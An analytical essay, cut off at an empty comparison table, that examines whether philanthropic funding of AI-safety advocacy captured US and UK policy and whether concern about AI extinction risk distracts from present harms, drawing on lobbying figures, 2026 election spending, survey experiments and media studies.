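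The Examiner's own example suggests that "industry" is the wrong word. At least two fellows worked on export controls for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, although his office wouldn't say whether the fellow had any part in it. Such a rule would reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's sales abroad but might help American AI developers get hardware, so the industry's interests are divided. People who support the rule on safety grounds mostly want to keep the chips from China's military.

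Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks political donors. Horizon is still recruiting, and a notice at Rutgers invites applications for posts that start by August 2027. In its 2025 review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon credits its programmes with moving over 150 people into technology policy in three years. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and supports the programme, found in its own evaluation, also titled *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that every fellow who had finished by then was still in policy or public service. Other organisations, including the Federation of American Scientists and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now run similar schemes.

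Several new think tanks also appeared within a few months of each other, and Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most had links to effective altruism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was funded through an organisation that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation funded it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction that spring, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

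So funders paid, and still pay, for people and institutions on both sides of the aisle. How much this outweighed everyone else's spending is harder to establish, because the available totals measure different things. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million over its whole history. Loi and colleagues give $336 million, from a 2023 tally, and describe all of it as alignment research, although Matsakis's description also covers policy work. In November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, with workers' rights and democracy among their priorities. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, a total that covers all subjects, including tax and competition law. Horizon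 spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

These figures suggest that catastrophic risk had a real advantage in philanthropy, though not an overwhelming one once other foundations responded. In lobbying, the large companies had far more money than anyone else. A dollar spent on a fellow in a senator's office probably buys more influence than a dollar spent on a lobbyist, but it would have to buy far more to offset a 26-to-1 gap.

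### Did they set the agenda?

The best evidence that this network shaped policy comes from the autumn of 2023. The Examiner reports that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation and a prominent figure in effective altruism, told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due from the White House the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. O'Sullivan notes that the order mentioned civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination, but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. In Britain, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce focused on extreme risks and included members with documented links to effective altruism. This suggests that people worried about catastrophe had an outsized part in setting both governments' agendas that year.

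O'Sullivan's third example is weaker. He complains that the European Union's AI Act, which does try to regulate present harms, "devotes a section" to the risks of the most capable models, but one section among many doesn't show that concern about catastrophe has captured the law. Biden's order doesn't support his whole argument either, because its attention to future danger led it to impose a present obligation on the largest developers, who had to share technical information with the government. That obligation lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

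Several critics attribute the influence more to a culture than to particular documents. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, each of which brings in recruits and reinforces shared beliefs. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, drew on their work before its publication to argue that this well-funded and well-connected group increasingly sets the terms of debate. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson objected that companies were investing in technical safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought technologists shouldn't decide by themselves which risks count. Nelson had led the White House office that wrote the Blueprint for an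 AI Bill of Rights.

A community's close ties and dedicated jobs board are some evidence that it is insular, but they are poor evidence that its arguments are bad or that officials accepted them for the money. Public health and economics recruit in much the same way.

Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, has a subtler worry, which applies even when politicians include present harms. Vice-President Harris, for example, spoke of the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen thinks that grouping everything under "safe AI" would limit people's demands to audits, standards and reports, leaving nobody able to challenge the collection of data or the loss of workers' power. He compares it with the Truman administration's "right to safety", which responded to white mob violence. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa,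 that policy defined the wrong as *lawless* violence, and reform turned into modernising the police. Later activists could object to unfair treatment of individual prisoners but had lost the language for objecting to the system itself.

The analogy is a good description of one kind of absorption, in which social-impact priorities survive only as items on a safety checklist. It has done less well as a prediction about politics. In November 2026, voters in American towns and counties decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that all but one went against the industry. Many of the measures were moratoriums or outright bans, so the people who voted for them evidently did not think an audit was the most they could ask for.

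Events in the autumn of 2026 also revived the capture argument. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asks why journalists took these claims on trust. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, so that even their confessions add to their authority. He calls the result "narrative capture".

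Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. But his claim that the industry imposed the extinction story doesn't fit his own history of it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Stephen Hawking's warnings, and MIRI, none of which was an AI company. The story came from outside the industry, and some firms adopted it later. When Coxon repeated it, he was accusing his employers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the danger. People who give up a job to say something are probably not saying it for money, though they can still be wrong.

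Concern about catastrophe rose while its best-known patrons were out of favour with the White House. This fits persuasion better than dependence on Open Philanthropy's favour in Washington, because in that case the change of administration should have quietened the debate. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was openly attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". That same month, House members of both parties asked their leaders to pass AI guardrails, in a letter urging Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). The letter is not conclusive evidence of persuasion, since politicians will cite events whatever their motives and Horizon still had fellows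 in Congress.

### Did the firms escape regulation?

Critics also have to show that attention to catastrophe kept other rules from becoming law and that firms benefited. Experiments can test whether it reduces public concern about present harm. The argument about firms rests on incentives. Loi and colleagues say that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". A firm loses nothing in the near term by worrying about superintelligence, because its profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and nobody survives if it escapes.

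This would be a strong argument if firms were asked only to worry. But mandatory testing, liability for disasters and the power to stop a release would all affect next year's accounts, however remote the disaster is. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) argues more modestly that apocalyptic fears are a useful distraction for people who oppose regulating AI by proven methods. He allows that existential risk deserves some attention, but would rather discuss the American military's reliance on AI targeting in Iran, which led it to bomb a school and kill over 100 children, or an insurer's alleged use of an error-prone model to deny claims.

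Opponents of regulation have mostly attacked talk of catastrophe, though Grossman's version implies they should welcome it. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047, which addressed the risk of mass casualties and very large financial damage. Google and Meta objected too. If worry about catastrophe helped companies avoid regulation, these three would have had little reason to fight a bill based on that worry.

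It is also doubtful, at least in the United States, that rules on present harms would have passed without the focus on existential risk. In July 2022, before ChatGPT and before most members of Congress had heard of existential risk from AI, a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have restricted discriminatory uses of personal data and required assessments of algorithms, but it never reached a vote of the full House. Congress has passed no law on frontier models either. Federal inaction covers both agendas and began before they were rivals, so something other than the fear of extinction must explain it.

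O'Sullivan is more convincing on how firms profit from the *promise* of superintelligence. A company that says it is about to build humanity's last invention can raise money without showing a steady profit, and he cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI and a valuation of $500 billion. But investors pay for the invention's power and don't need to believe that it might kill them. Andreessen, for example, regards such fears as nonsense and invests in AI on the promise alone.

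Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres would say that the promise of general AI and the fear of it have the same source. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of general AI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people in this tradition use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that concentrate power and harm marginalised groups. Their account may explain why enthusiasts and pessimists talk so much alike, but it is little help in working out who gains from a given bill, because people from the same tradition now fund opposing sides.

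O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI's board has the same difficulty. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. He returned within days with the help of Microsoft and most of the staff. O'Sullivan concludes that it was always about profit. Perhaps it was, but if commercial interests could override a board whose legal duty was to humanity, then the people with the money were not working to the same plan as the people committed to the mission.

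### The opposite charge

Investors and officials who dislike regulation also say that safety advocates want to capture the government, but they describe the opposite mechanism. Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) borrows a distinction from alcohol prohibition between Baptists, who sincerely wanted the ban, and bootleggers, who profited from it. In AI, he wrote, the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from competitors. David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Gage's guide to American AI politics, *The AI Factions* (2026), lists "regulation entrenches incumbents" among the convictions of what she calls the Tech Right.

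The two charges can't both be true of the same company at the same time. O'Sullivan expects fear of catastrophe to leave the leading firms with minimal regulation, while Sacks expects it to produce so much regulation that only those firms can bear it. Anthropic fits Sacks's theory better than OpenAI does, because Anthropic pays for campaigns for binding rules. A company that believed what it said would also do this, so the support alone doesn't reveal the motive.

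The design of the rules is more informative. A bill meant to protect incumbents would impose fixed costs so heavy that only large companies could absorb them. SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the incumbents and spared nearly all start-ups. Its critics had a better case that firms building on other companies' large models might have found fewer of them openly available. It is reasonable to worry that licensing schemes in general could entrench incumbents, but one would have to check each bill. The collective slowdown that leaders of AI companies called for in September 2026 deserves more suspicion, because it could also keep today's leading companies ahead.

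### What the money did in 2026

The 2026 midterm campaign was the first in which AI interests spent heavily against each other. Most of the money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on an election if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Gage describes three groups.

| Network | Main sources of money | What it wants | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation, with one federal law that overrides the states | Won in safe seats, lost its competitive races |
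| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; smaller gifts from Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To change who controls AI and make the industry's money toxic | All 11 of its targets lost |

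By her count, industry groups spent $27.9 million on federal races, the safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million, and AI ethics groups spent nothing. These totals are rough. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker that puts AI spending at $79 million. Leading the Future also began with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, so it may have used much more than it reported spending on federal candidates. On the other side, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donations on elections.

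Still, these figures fit neither theory of capture well. Some of the richest people in AI, including the president of OpenAI, paid to defeat candidates who wanted rules against catastrophe, while another leading developer paid to promote such rules. Anyone who says that incumbents gain from the safety agenda has to explain why incumbents spent tens of millions of dollars on opposing sides of it. Critics have a stronger case about the imbalance between safety and ethics, because a wealthy company backed safety while the people who study discrimination had no campaign money.

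The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. In the June Democratic primary for a House seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's account. He came second, but this does not prove that industry money could punish a safety advocate, because he had nearly twice as much money on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network's spending determined whether the district's next representative would care about the subject.

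After that the industry grew cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says this was the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage adds House races in Montana and North Carolina, which it also lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Crypto firms, whose methods Leading the Future had copied, spent much more and did little better. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

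The result isn't good evidence of a mandate for preventing extinction. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the populist groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat with Public First's support, but he ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was always going to win. Hashim thinks that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, which is compatible with Hashim's view if most of them would have voted the same way regardless. Hashim expects the election to matter more for what follows, because he thinks members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's money and strong legislation on frontier models has become much more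 likely.

The 2026 campaign itself was mostly about issues other than existential risk. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democrats used messages about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, and it cites estimates of $60 million for the advertising. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using these messages, so it has reason to stress the numbers. According to its analysis, the most common theme connected these companies and their data centres with the cost of living or with corruption in Washington. Candidates also raised the protection of children, health insurers' use of AI to deny coverage, and the dangers of AI. Hiring bias and the monitoring of workers, which are central to O'Sullivan's complaint, don't appear in that list, and concerns about the cost of living did more to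 displace them than concerns about extinction.

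## Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

Since 2023, critics have also argued more broadly that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. This distraction argument doesn't depend on capture, because a sincere warning can draw attention away from other problems as easily as a paid one. The claim is causal, so evidence can support or undermine it, but in 2023 people on both sides mostly asserted their answer without offering any.

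### The argument and its premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts because they found few academic papers that set it out. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

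1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist later.

The linking premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. Swoboda and colleagues doubt all of this. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

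Funding for generative AI did rise, nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction, which is more plausible than the fear attracting the investment. They add that more investment could also support work on current problems. That is possible, but investors in AI companies aren't usually funding work such as bias audits.

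Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies dominated policy discussions by playing risks down, which shows that executives don't need to invoke existential risk to be influential. The comparison also makes AI executives who sign a statement about extinction look unusual, which is what the critics wanted explained. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and others with no such commercial interest signed the same statement.

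Swoboda and colleagues offer thin evidence on how companies frame the debate. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called his company's inaccurate and biased AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Later that year, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped them from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take these cases to mean that companies worry about present embarrassments and would rather suppress talk of danger than exploit it. But a chief executive who apologises for a scandal reveals little about what he wants legislators to discuss. They also concede that companies could cause some distraction if they talked only about hypothetical systems and played down current harms.

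Their reply about politicians is better. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order covered both present harms and the largest models. These examples count against the idea that politicians who hear about extinction neglect other harms, though only a wider comparison of statutes could show whether laws on one kind of harm crowd out laws on the other.

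Swoboda and colleagues dispute the linking premise. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum and that interest in one danger can increase interest in others, though they allow that there may be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on removing prejudiced and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about superintelligence might think this achieves very little.

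Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument requires all four effects, but critics need to show only one way for distraction to happen. The simplest, which is not among the four, is that people and institutions may have too little time for everything.

### The case from finite attention

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which made the complaint famous, was mainly about who benefits from talk of doom and who gets to speak about AI. It objected that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominated the conversation. The editors wanted Britain's coming summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities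 most at risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), written by someone who didn't expect doom, complained that the editorial had dismissed the danger without engaging with it.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, one of the four a vice president at Google, explains how concern about extinction could distract from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so a frightening topic can absorb a whole field's attention even if nobody intends it to. Making extinction a "global priority", as the 2023 statement asked, would therefore leave less attention and money for everything else. Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop. They compare it to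 defence against asteroids, which they think deserves some money but much less than the move to clean energy, because a large strike is so improbable.

They also claim that giving priority to existential risk may make known risks harder to deal with, but not the other way round. If a parliament has time for ten bills, a bill on hiring software uses up a place just as a bill on superintelligence does, so scarcity alone can't produce this asymmetry. It depends on their further claim that work on present problems also guards against extinction. They think a rogue system would need people to hand it weapons or fall for its manipulation, so limits on autonomous weapons and defences against today's scams would stop it too. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would probably find ways around people who tried to withhold resources from it, and anyone who agrees with this reply has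 no reason to accept the asymmetry.

Even if attention is scarce, the attention given to extinction may not come from present harms. A senator who starts reading about superintelligence might spend less time on hiring algorithms, or she might spend less on cryptocurrency instead. She might also become interested in AI for the first time and go on to read about hiring algorithms.

### What headlines do to people's worries

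The best experimental evidence concerns individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, and nobody took part in more than one.

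Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

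Participants then rated various outcomes. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause an outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"). They realised that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely it was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would look true by luck, so they adjusted the P values for the number of tests. A P value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

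| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
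| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and in Study 1 they also raised concern about immediate harms. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

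One result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P value narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Study 3 was larger and found a slight rise. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but is consistent with a small one. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points. If extinction headlines make bias or job loss seem less serious, the effect is probably slight.

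The experiments are less informative about the effects of years of coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so any lasting effect of that news would be present in every group.

### Why this doesn't settle what institutions do

Someone can rate their concern about both bias and extinction at nine out of ten, but a committee chair with one free afternoon can't hold a full hearing on each. Even if every voter worried about both, a legislature could spend its session on catastrophe because its advisers cared more about it, and a foundation could prioritize it because its founder did. Conversely, a parliament could discuss only jobs while the public feared catastrophe.

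In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the dangers of treating AI as if it were human, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about agenda-setting, funding, expertise or regulatory attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

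Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, responded to the experiments by admitting he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in people's opinions from distraction among the coalitions that try to influence policy, and thought neither had happened. He said that since Biden's 2023 order, safety and ethics advocates had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

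### Searches, followers and grants

For evidence beyond individual opinion, Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who compared what happened before and after the extinction warnings that spring. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side, but he criticised both sides for making claims without data.

Grunewald used data on Google searches since January 2022 for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and well-known ethics researchers and organisations. General interest in AI could raise searches for both existential risk and algorithmic bias, so a simple correlation between the two would be misleading. His causal model therefore holds general interest in AI constant to estimate how much interest in existential risk adds to searches for the other topics. The estimate is valid only if nothing else drives both interest in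 existential risk and searches for those topics.

According to the model, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches for existential risk lowers searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.44 to −0.10). It raises searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3 (0.06 to 0.49). These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from an average week to one busier than 62 percent of weeks. Ten of the 14 estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for "AI ethics" was −0.1, with an interval that excludes zero, which gives the critics slight support.

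Grunewald called this weak evidence. His model almost certainly leaves out other causes, and copyright extends far beyond AI. The model also implies that interest in existential risk slightly *reduced* searches for Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. That is hard to believe, so other effects of that size in the results don't deserve much trust either.

He also found that ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during and after that spring as before. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Narayanan each gained many around that time. But journalists were asking them about the extinction warnings, so some of the new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in biased software.

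The grants are more solid evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. Grunewald noted that foundations can take many months to decide, so a change of mood that spring might not have affected their grants by August.

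More than three years later, funding on both sides has grown. In October 2025, ten foundations announced a five-year, $500 million programme for democracy, education, culture, labour and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Funding for AI safety has grown faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025 and reports that it is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Coefficient Giving alone is therefore allocating about ten times as much this year as the ten foundations have promised per year on average.

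A gap this wide affects who gets heard, but it is evidence of distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Ford and MacArthur have increased their spending on AI's social effects since 2023. Coefficient's main donors have paid for work on catastrophic risks for years, and nothing suggests they would have spent this money on workers' rights. New donors could be different, because someone newly rich from AI may hear about one cause before the other. The OpenAI Foundation could be a better test, because a single organisation is deciding how much to spend on model safety, protection against biological attacks and AI's economic effects. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, but as of 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, its name for the safety work.

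### What newspapers and parliaments discuss

Doomsday talk didn't dominate the news, although the *Nature* editors described it as dominating debates about AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI. The articles came from national outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and each could mention several kinds of negative effect.

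| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (including jobs, the economy and political manipulation) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (including privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (including over-reliance and mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (including abusive and violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0 percent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent). These shares are uncertain because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often due to paywalls, and the language model that sorted the risks made many mistakes. They also report shares only for the whole period, which could hide a temporary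 surge in existential-risk coverage in the spring of 2023 that displaced other stories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that journalists put more weight on tangible social harms than the research literature does.

African outlets mentioned existential risk least. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the usual list of immediate harms does not adequately describe AI's dangers for the Global South, and neither do the utopian and dystopian stories. Its example of a danger already present is the kind of misinformation campaign that Kenya experienced even before large language models. The argument that concern about extinction distracts from present harms usually assumes that everyone agrees on what those harms are.

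Parliamentary speeches are a more direct measure of political attention. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of those that connected the technology with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches connecting the two therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

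Chueri and Törnberg didn't count speeches about extinction, so they can't rule out that discussion of work would have grown even faster without those speeches. But work is one of the main present concerns, and its share of the debate about AI nearly doubled in the three years after extinction became front-page news, which suggests little crowding out.

Speakers talked about work, but only 2.3 percent of the responses they proposed were about compensating people who lose out from AI, a category in which Chueri and Törnberg included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income. Investing in AI or helping people adopt it made up 55.2 percent of responses, regulating or restricting it 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right politicians mostly presented AI as an opportunity, and regulation was the main response only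 on the radical left. If something is keeping people who lose out off the agenda in these parliaments, it is more likely to be enthusiasm for adopting AI than fear of extinction. Chueri and Törnberg suggest another explanation, that there may not yet be enough people who have clearly lost out to organise around compensation.

### Which dangers move people to act

Some campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously have concluded that warning about it is a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Sixty percent worried about AI's effects on relationships, and 57 percent about its effects on jobs.

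The survey measured only concern, so Trippenbach and colleagues ran a separate test of willingness to act in October 2025, with 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

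Messages about present harms did not always do better than messages about future ones. Those about inequality also did badly, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond to what is concrete and close to their own lives, which would explain why messages about inequality did worse than those about children. But each theme had only three messages, so wording could matter a lot. One message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a representative. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but seldom connected the danger with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

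The researchers work for campaign and advocacy organisations, and they hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create public demand for measures against AI's risks in general, including the catastrophic ones. They want present harms to draw attention to extinction risk, which critics say distracts from those harms. Their search data suggest why. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and Britain's summit, so the subject is unlikely to have distracted the public from much. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The resignations and warnings of autumn 2026 may have increased public interest in extinction, but these surveys are too early to show it.

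### Where attention really is scarce

The distraction argument is weakest as a claim about what people worry about, and it has little support as a claim about the total attention or money that present harms receive. It holds up better for institutions with a fixed number of places to fill, where one concern can push out another. Three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's 2023 summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said beforehand that they didn't mean to minimise bias, misinformation or automation, which they thought existing international and national processes could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparison with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others.

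That is a reasonable division of labour as long as the others do their part. To show that an institution was distracted, a critic would need more specific evidence, such as a bill on automated hiring that had enough support to pass but lost its place in the calendar to a bill on catastrophe. Richards and colleagues offer hypothetical examples, but no case like this. Some legislators have also warned against distraction. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

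Even a proven case of distraction wouldn't settle which side was right. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was a poor substitute for one about the size of the risks. A legislature that postponed a hearing on hiring software to focus on extinction risk might have made the right choice if AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, but it would have made a serious mistake if the chance is as small as that of an asteroid strike.

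## What changed when government summits and institutes moved away from "safety"?

When Britain left bias and job losses off the main agenda of its 2023 summit, it assumed that other bodies would deal with them. Later summits gradually gave less attention to catastrophe. The Seoul summit of 2024 put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, the Paris summit of 2025 replaced safety with "action", and the New Delhi summit of 2026 was about "impact". This shift allows a test of the distraction argument, since if concern about catastrophe had been crowding out social-impact priorities, those priorities should have gained as that concern receded. It is only a rough test because the hosts, the American president and the amount of money in the AI industry changed too.

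| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
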